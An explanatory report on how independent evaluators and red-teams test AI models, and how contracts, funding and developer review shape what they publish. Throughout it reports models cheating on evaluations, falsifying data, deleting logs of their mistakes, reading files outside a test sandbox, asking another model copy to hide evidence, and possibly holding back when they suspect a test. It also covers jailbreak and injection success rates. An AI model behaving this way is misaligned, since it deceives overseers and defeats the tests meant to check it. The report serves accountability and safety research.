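# How independent evaluators and red-teams disclose what they find about AI models

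## Who tests AI models from outside, and how a finding reaches the public

The companies that build AI models, called developers, test them before release, and so do people outside those companies. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it gives false accounts of its own work. Groups called red-teams deliberately attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

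Only part of what outside testers find becomes public. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often release a new model with a system card, a report that may summarise outside tests, and some testers publish their own reports. How much these reports include depends on contracts, deadlines, the testers' own caution and perhaps who pays them. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of testing organisations, called transparency "quite poor overall right now" in a September 2026 NPR news report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

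### The testers

Developers test their own models first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, describes internal teams that assess a model's dangerous capabilities and the measures meant to contain them. It says outsiders can confirm the results, bring independent methods or supply expertise.

Some outside testers are contractors. The developer hires them, sets the task and receives the results. A contractor's findings may be as good as anyone else's, but the developer decides what happens to them. An independent evaluator forms its own conclusions and is free to publish them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence as the ability to exercise judgement over methods and interpretation, and to communicate findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data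 and access. It also requires that the evaluator have the means to run and repeat its tests, and be able to keep operating over time. By that measure, many outside testers are only partly independent. For example, a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release, needs access that only the developer can grant.

Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and whether their developers could lose control of them. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It was a non-profit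 until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand was growing and that it doubted a non-profit could meet it. It also announced a separate product arm that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Large consultancies have also entered the field. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership under which evaluators from Accenture would have employee-like access to the company.

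Governments run their own institutes. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). The network dates from November 2024 and was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members sometimes test models jointly, though not on equal terms. Adan and colleagues found that in a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. There is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

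Academics mostly work publicly, using benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) such as Stanford's HELM. Unaffiliated researchers and red-teams have no agreement with the developer and test whatever is publicly available, so they don't have to show anyone a draft before publishing. But they risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, so some researchers have called for a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith within set rules.

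### One finding, from the test to the public

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives an unreleased model 200 office tasks, and in 12 of them the model deletes a log of a mistake it made. Many steps have to succeed before anyone outside the evaluator and the developer hears about it.

An outside evaluation can produce a finding only if it takes place, and developers' policies don't always guarantee that it will. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". They warn that a developer that decides case by case may be more willing to invite a review when it expects a favourable result.

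Short testing periods also limit what evaluators can disclose. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before release; SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard of minimum operating conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. An evaluator with four days may well spot the 12 runs but not have time to rule out a fault in its own test set-up, and a careful evaluator will hedge a result like that or leave it out.

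A finding is also confidential at first. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a practice in which only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, everyone else at METR knows the model by an animal codename, and the team works on a secret copy of the code. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and the policy covers relationships with AI companies as well as access to models. These rules guard against leaks, and few developers would hand over an unreleased model without something similar. But they also mean that fewer colleagues could question a decision to leave something out.

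The developer normally reads a finding before the public does. METR's pilot assessments inside developers worked this way, and Charnock and colleagues assume any future ones will too. At this stage the developer can correct errors in the finding and fix the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described such a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests to NPR. Fixes are desirable, but once one is made, the finding concerns a version that no customer will use. It is then easy to cut a sentence from the report saying, for example, that an earlier version sometimes deleted logs.

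How much the developer can withhold at this stage depends largely on the contract. An approval right lets it block the text altogether, while a redaction right lets it remove only specified information. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which the developer may block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review.

After all this, a report's wording can still weaken a finding. Twelve runs in 200 is 6%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. Both "in rare cases" and "in up to one task in ten" are defensible descriptions. Whoever has editorial control, the power to settle a report's conclusions, wording and emphasis, chooses between them. In a related example from Charnock and colleagues, there may be pressure to omit a near-miss from a summary because it harmed nobody, even though it exposed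 a real weakness.

The last decision is where and when to publish. Findings can appear in the developer's system card, but NPR found that these cards can give little detail about how the testers reached their results. Some evaluators instead publish in full on their own websites. If the report on the deleted logs appears a month after the release, it may still be useful to researchers, but the first customers will already have decided whether to use the model.

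### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for a review. They meant the scale for assessments by outsiders working inside a developer, but it fits other outside tests equally well.

| Level | What becomes public | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, including whether a review took place | Nobody outside knows that anyone looked |
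| Statement that a review occurred | Developer, purpose and dates | An evaluator tested the model for deceptive behaviour in May |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations, without detailed evidence | The model sometimes deletes records of its mistakes, and the developer should protect its logs |
| Detailed report | All of the above, with methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions | 12 of 200 runs, how the tasks worked, and what else might explain the deletions |

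An evaluator that publishes nothing reveals no vulnerabilities or trade secrets. Developers may also be more willing to admit reviewers on these terms, and the reviewers can still improve a developer's practices from within, but the developer faces no public pressure to act. If the evaluator discloses only that a review took place, readers may assume the result was good. With a summary, the public learns what the evaluator concluded but has to take it on trust. Only a detailed report lets other people check the reasoning, but it takes the longest to prepare and carries the most risk of revealing sensitive information.

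Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights for the developer and editorial control for the evaluator. They concede that stricter terms may mean fewer reviews as long as reviews are voluntary. An exit clause, which lets the developer cut a report down to a bare statement, makes it easier for developers to take part. But they can use it when the findings are adverse, so the reports that do appear will lean towards good news.

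### Why evaluators themselves hold things back

Not every omission is the developer's doing. Evaluators have reasons of their own to withhold, and some of them are good.

The clearest reason to withhold details is an information hazard, which is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote for the international network's series on good practice, recommends maximum transparency by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the test's purpose and method, the model version and settings they used, how uncertain the results are and any conflicts of interest. The guidance makes exceptions for hazardous details. A test of knowledge about chemical or biological weapons may contain detailed questions and answers on how to make them, and a full account of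 how a red-team got past a model's safeguards would show the next attacker how to do it. In such cases, evaluators should describe how they built and checked the test but leave out its contents.

How much to disclose depends largely on the audience. The ministry distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, which may need every detail to repair the flaw. In the invented case, the public could learn how often the model deletes its logs, while only the developer receives the prompts that trigger the deletions.

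Once a benchmark is public, later models may also be trained on its questions, and a high score then shows little about how they would do on anything new. The ministry advises evaluators to keep some questions back, but how many is in dispute. A developer could use even a published sample to generate similar questions and train on those, so the guidance concludes that only withholding a large share reduces the risk substantially. If evaluators do this, outsiders cannot repeat the test.

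By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) starts every new project at the strictest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to share the work more widely must justify doing so. This rule and the ministry's may still lead to the same reports, since Apollo's covers research that may turn out to be dangerous and the ministry's covers results that someone is about to report. They differ when nobody makes a decision, because Apollo's rule then keeps the work private.

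Scientific doubt is a subtler reason, which METR (2025) describes with unusual candour in notes on scientific communication from August of that year. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked with and without AI tools. They were slower with the tools, although they had expected to be faster. METR worried that readers would conclude that AI tools are useless, which many of its own staff did not believe. It considered playing down the slowdown and leading with how poorly the programmers had estimated the tools' effect, a finding that had stronger statistical support and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere.

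METR decided against hiding the slowdown to steer readers to the right lesson, because its staff might have had the lesson wrong. If they were overrating AI, hiding the slowdown would have compounded their error. Publishing only the data would not have worked either, because hurried readers misread data and other people would write the headlines with less care. METR put the slowdown in the title of its main chart and surrounded it with as much context as would fit. It had learned from an earlier paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which many people took to cover all tasks when it covered only software tasks that a program can score.

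No developer had a veto over that trial, and METR says it was free to publish the result because it is an independent non-profit. An evaluator testing an unreleased model faces the same choices about what to emphasize, but the developer is also involved. The evaluator will have seen trade secrets, some of which may be evidence that readers need. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should at least say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

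The evaluator will probably also want to test the company's next model. Adan and colleagues note from earlier work that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure face pressure to avoid findings that might end their access. They can feel this pressure without any explicit censorship. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project and sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". It is very hard to know how often fear of losing access has changed a report, because the evidence is mostly testimony and reasoning about incentives, and readers can't see what an evaluator left out.

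### Who pays

METR depends on donations. It accepts free model access and computing credits from AI companies, which it calls significant, but no money, and it refuses gifts from frontier AI companies' employees or made at their direction. Its earlier rule was looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these stayed below half of its funding. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office, and the British government's AI Security Institute is among its supporters. METR can evidently afford its restrictions on funding, since its *Updates* put new commitments at around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

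Apollo Research takes the opposite view, arguing that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as in more established industries. It generally asks its clients for one. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules address the incentive to give a good result for more money, but they do less to address the wish to be hired again. Apollo's new product arm adds a further complication because it is seeking its first customers among companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which include the developers Apollo evaluates.

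Other testers have more than one source of funding. The research group Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*, but it also has contracts with government bodies and AI companies, including Google. When Accenture became Anthropic's evaluator, the two firms already had a business relationship in which Accenture promoted the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies. NPR noted that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

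Refusing fees does not make an evaluator fully independent, as METR has acknowledged. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, it wrote that access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". A firm that depends on fees may not survive a quarrel with a developer. A donor-funded evaluator can survive one financially, but it still loses access to the developer's model.

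Readers have seldom been able to judge any of this for themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 2 for each topic. Limitations averaged 1.30, the testers' access and resources 0.35, and how the testers were chosen and paid 0.15. Only three reports scored above zero on selection and pay, all written by developers. The reports by METR, Apollo and the British institute each scored zero. AEF-1, which came later, includes questions about conflicts of interest, and several evaluators have voluntarily adopted it.

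## GPT-5 and its outside testers: how many were used, named and published

Nine outside organisations tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, which released the model in August 2025. The count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety in a recurring index. In November 2025 it compared how eight developers used outside testers, based on the developers' technical reports and survey answers. OpenAI named three times as many testers as the other seven companies together.

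### Nine testers, two known reports

SecureBio tested GPT-5's biology capabilities, and Pattern Labs tested its cyberattack skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself beyond its developer's control or commit sabotage. Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behaviour. Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI models, and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried to get past the safeguards. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did the same and also measured the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. Microsoft's AI Red Team tested for a broad range of harms, including psychological ones, though Microsoft is only loosely an outsider because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

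At least two of the nine testers published their own reports on GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (19 November 2025) links to one by METR and one by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), both published after OpenAI had reviewed them. OpenAI offered these only as examples, so there may be more. But neither its post nor the institute's survey identifies a separate GPT-5 report from SecureBio, Apollo, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft or the two government institutes. As far as those two sources show, the public learned about these seven testers' findings only through OpenAI's system card.

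METR warned at the top of its GPT-5 report that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. It accepted the same condition again in 2026, for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the warning, readers could not have known that OpenAI's communications staff had approved the text, though they still can't know how the report would have read without the review.

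The figure of nine covers only organisations. OpenAI also invited a panel of individual experts to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which answers even harmful requests. The experts scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included the exercise in the system card.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own tests on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, which takes infrastructure that few outsiders have. It then published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Few developers publish such disagreements with reviewers, although here too readers had only OpenAI's account.

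### What the contracts allow

In the same post, OpenAI released what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The tester is a "Supplier" in some excerpts and a "Researcher" in another, so they probably come from more than one contract, and a given tester may have agreed to only some of these clauses.

The first clause lets a tester use its results for research, teaching or academic publication if the use isn't commercial, it reveals no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit refusals to those grounds or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond.

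A second provision makes an unreleased model's outputs confidential, along with any work the tester produced by using it. A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not made that particular version public by the time the tester wants to publish. The invented evaluator of the previous section saw a model delete logs of its mistakes in 12 of 200 runs. Those runs stop being confidential under this provision if OpenAI releases the version that was tested, but stay confidential if it fixes the fault and releases only a later version. The provision is therefore likely to keep secret the findings serious enough to make the developer change the model. This could apply to GPT-5, whose testers received early versions as well as the final candidates for release.

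Another excerpt is broader and makes everything the "Supplier" produces confidential, so the evaluator would need written approval whichever version it tested.

As an exception, a "Researcher" may publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the version that the public can use. The Future of Life Institute likewise says that, after release, evaluators may publish freely on tests that they run independently on the deployed model. The invented evaluator could therefore open an ordinary account, repeat its 200 tasks and publish what it found. But its results would come only after the model was already in use, and it would be testing the model with all its safeguards on, while some of GPT-5's testers had versions without filters or without safety training. It would also lack the full record of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI showed to several testers.

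The duty of confidentiality in the "Researcher" excerpt expires two years after OpenAI discloses the information, so a tester could disclose in July 2027 what it learned in July 2025. By then the information would be mostly of historical interest, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 13 months after GPT-5. Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, but the excerpt doesn't say who decides what counts as one. A tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

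Finally, the terms of the "Supplier" contract are themselves confidential, so a tester bound by that clause couldn't freely tell a journalist whether the developer could block its report. METR's note on GPT-5 did disclose the approval requirement, but OpenAI had approved the note. The November post eased this problem somewhat. Under the contract, information stops being confidential once it becomes public through no fault of the tester, so testers can presumably now discuss the clauses that OpenAI released, though the rest remain confidential.

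### The other developers in the survey

Anthropic named two testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the British institute and Apollo Research, which were also on OpenAI's list. Both looked for misaligned behaviour, such as self-preservation or strategic deception. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce. The testers could publish independently after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted the text, and Anthropic also wrote its own summary of their findings.

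Google DeepMind used outside groups to test Gemini 2.5 Pro but named none of them, so readers could not ask the testers for their own view. It paid the groups for their time and let them choose their own methods. The groups gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's own experts rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports. Google also left the testers of Gemini 3, its next major model, unnamed, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, complained about this.

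xAI said that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, but not from whom. On paper its terms were good. The testers had more than five weeks with the model, against two to three weeks for the longest test of GPT-5, and they could use a version without safety training or filters. They could also publish after company review or possible redaction. But nobody can check whether testers have used such a right without knowing who they are.

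Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the most permissive rule, which lets testers publish without the company's approval once a model is out. The tester it named was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the country's industry ministry and looked at "general safety issues". The survey mentions no report from the academy. Even with a developer's permission, a body that answers to a ministry may have its own reasons not to publish.

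The survey found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though someone may still have tested them. The entries for xAI and Z.ai are based only on what the companies told the institute.

Five of the eight developers reported outside tests, and three named a tester. Those three gave twelve names in total, but Apollo and the British institute each appear twice, so they named only ten different organisations.

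### What gets through in a system card

OpenAI's system card was the only known way for most of GPT-5's testers to make their findings public. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI writes a summary of the tester's main findings and shows it to the tester before release to confirm that the facts are right. It may also print excerpts that both sides have agreed on. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the card, so testers can correct errors but can't insist that it include a missing result.

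These summaries can still be detailed and include unfavourable results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by five named organisations. The British institute placed the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether it would attack outside systems that were not part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI also printed the institute's caveats that the model often suspected it was in a simulation, and that the institute had too little time to finish testing how well people can monitor the model.

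Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, and OpenAI included that judgement in the card even though it undercut a favourable result.

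Apollo used six test environments, but the card gives a rate of misbehaviour for only one, so readers can't tell whether the model misbehaved in the other five.

The other three named testers' summaries are mostly scores. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, but none of the seven hardest. Gray Swan tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in material the model was reading. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. SecureBio found that the safeguards blocked 82.9% of the requests it thought the model should refuse, up from 66.2%. The model also answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

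OpenAI discloses much less in the card about four private red-teaming organisations that looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It doesn't name them. It reports that none found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria, but not how long they searched or how many weaker attacks they submitted.

OpenAI had set a higher standard a few months earlier in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends that outside reports state what claim the test supports, what the tasks were, which system the evaluators tested and how much time and money they spent. Reports should also explain how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities and checked for distortions, such as cheating or awareness of being tested. The recommendation is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". Apollo's part of the Astra card meets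 much of this standard, but the paragraphs on the four red-teams leave out most of what a reader would need to judge their search.

Some summaries are even shorter. In the overview of its June 2026 system card, Anthropic stated that its Mythos 5 model remained well below the level of its human engineers at AI research, and added in one sentence that METR's testing was consistent with this. In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. An outside tester, identified only as "a partner", had observed this. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but because it didn't name the partner, readers cannot ask whether the partner agrees with the rating.

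When a card includes several testers, readers can at least see where results disagree. OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra. As Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two individual experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Checking that guess would require the detailed test records, which a summary leaves out.

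### Used, named and published

The table lists the institute's figures, current as of November 2025, alongside later models. A dash means the row's source doesn't establish whether any tester published a separate report.

| Model and developer | Date of count | Outside testers used | Named | Published separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 snapshot | 9 | 9 | At least 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2025 snapshot | 2 | 2 | – |
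| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 snapshot | Some, number not given | 0 | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 snapshot | Some, number not given | 0 | – |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | 2025 snapshot | 1 | 1 | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 2025 snapshot | None mentioned | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Late 2025 | Some, number not given | 0 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | At least 1 | At least 1 | – |
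| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 2026 | At least 1 | Described as "a partner" | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 5 to 9 | 5 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | At least 4, plus 2 individual experts | At least 4 | – |

The number of testers for GPT-6 Astra is given as a range because the four unnamed red-teams may include some of the five organisations that OpenAI names elsewhere in the card. If they don't overlap, OpenAI used as many testers as it had for GPT-5 but named only five of them. METR and CAISI both tested GPT-5, but the main part of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't list either as a tester.

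The last column has the most gaps because developers' documents are a poor source for it. A system card may name a model's testers, but it isn't meant to track what they publish later. Readers have to search each tester's website for that, which is impossible when the tester is unnamed.

### The case for review and the case against

OpenAI gives two reasons for reviewing outside reports before they appear, accuracy and confidentiality.

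An outsider with a few days of access can easily misjudge a model. OpenAI says in its playbook that the software around a model, which gives it tools and keeps track of long tasks, can determine whether an ability shows up in a test. Scores can also be too high. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a person, before a model starts to fail. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, and without those runs the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

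This example is a better argument for careful checking than for a veto, because the correction came out of METR's own evaluation. Developers make mistakes too. Within three weeks of publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health test it had set up wrongly. It also withdrew a chart it thought confusing. No outside evaluator could have held up the card until those problems were fixed, and the late corrections seem to have harmed nobody. An evaluator's report could work the same way, with the developer commenting on a draft and the evaluator correcting any remaining errors after publication.

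Confidentiality is the stronger reason. While testing GPT-6 Astra, Irregular found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It found more with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). One let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Publishing the details before the flaws are fixed would put many people at risk, so Irregular is reporting them privately first.

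Confidentiality can also improve testing. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has shown METR and Apollo its models' reasoning under agreements that protect what they see. In one of Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, the model had reason to believe that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. It still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers.

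Neither reason requires the power to block a whole report, because a right to redact would keep unrepaired flaws and trade secrets confidential equally well. OpenAI may never have used its approval right except to remove such details. It says it wants testers to publish, and some do, including METR and Irregular. But a tester whose report OpenAI had blocked might be unable to say so, because its work and its contract are confidential.

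Critics also object to how much the public has to take on trust. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the British institute found a jailbreak that worked on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had given it. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its outside red-teams had confirmed the fix, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." That is slightly unfair if the red-teams were competent and independent, but outsiders can't check this when a developer doesn't name its red-teams or publish their reports.

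Mowshowitz has proposed a modest remedy, which he suggested to Google for Gemini 3. Developers would name their testers, who would confirm the basic facts on release day and say whether they had seen anything alarming. Their detailed reports could follow later. This would burden developers very little and reveal no trade secrets. But under the approval clause OpenAI published, testers would need written permission to make even that short a statement.

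## GPT-5.6 Sol: a report the developer had to approve

On 26 June 2026, METR published a short summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's most capable model and had not yet been released. As with METR's GPT-5 report, OpenAI had to approve the text first. METR explained in a footnote how the approval had worked, so readers can compare what OpenAI was allowed to do with what METR says it did.

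OpenAI gave METR the final model, access to its raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version that presumably lacked some safeguards. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report, a study of four developers, none of which had the right to approve it. METR thinks limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control, so it concentrated on what the model could do rather than how it tended to behave.

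### How the time horizon works

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks would take a skilled person, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success p is roughly

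p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 10 hours would complete two-thirds of five-hour tasks and one-third of 20-hour tasks.

The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that it is easy to mistake for how long a model can keep working. A model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours.

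METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. Time-horizon estimates for the strongest models, which can do nearly all the short tasks, depend mostly on those 31.

### Three estimates from the same runs

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

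METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the choice made an enormous difference.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In an invented example, a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The same ten runs can therefore put the task beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly on it.

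Each method involves a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes the model would have failed every time, which is too harsh if it could have solved some of the tasks but found cheating quicker. Counting them as successes is too generous, because finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have worked it out.

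Discarding the attempts is a fair compromise only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. That is why the interval is so wide, reaching 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

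METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest, nearly seven working weeks, is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The two lower figures depend on METR having caught the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as an honest success. Sol's highest figure is more than 20 times its lowest, whereas removing GPT-5.4's cheating runs roughly halved that model's estimate.

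Measurement doesn't seem to have become easier since. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### What a single figure would have hidden

If METR had followed its usual method and published only the 11.3-hour figure, Sol would have looked roughly as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Publishing only the 270-hour figure would have made Sol look like an alarming leap. Readers who saw just one of the figures would not have known that the result depended mainly on a scoring rule.

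Adding the 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours wouldn't have solved this, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen to count cheating as failure. Both of the other estimates fall outside it.

Readers given a single figure may also compare it with earlier ones. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Sol's 11.3 hours would be a fourfold increase in seven months. That may be about right, but METR changed its set of tasks between the two estimates, and Sol's figure depends far more on how METR treated cheating.

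METR didn't publish Sol's cheating rate, the number of runs or the results on individual tasks, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but can't repeat METR's calculation.

Without a usable time horizon, METR judged how dangerous the model was from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. That judgement seems reasonable, but it is less independent than a measurement would have been, because some of the evidence came from the developer. The long-term trend is also weak evidence of whether a particular model has departed from it.

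METR's other main judgement also relied on the developer. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved during use inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also approved of OpenAI's policy of not training the model against its visible reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

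METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to evade detection, and that tests before release can't rule this out. Transformer thought the reassurance was less comforting because Apollo Research found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without saying so.

### What OpenAI could do and what it did

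METR said in its footnote that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, but that METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had become public. Both of METR's main judgements relied at least partly on evidence that OpenAI had shared privately, so the right to block probably covered the conclusions readers would care about most, except where OpenAI had since published the same evidence.

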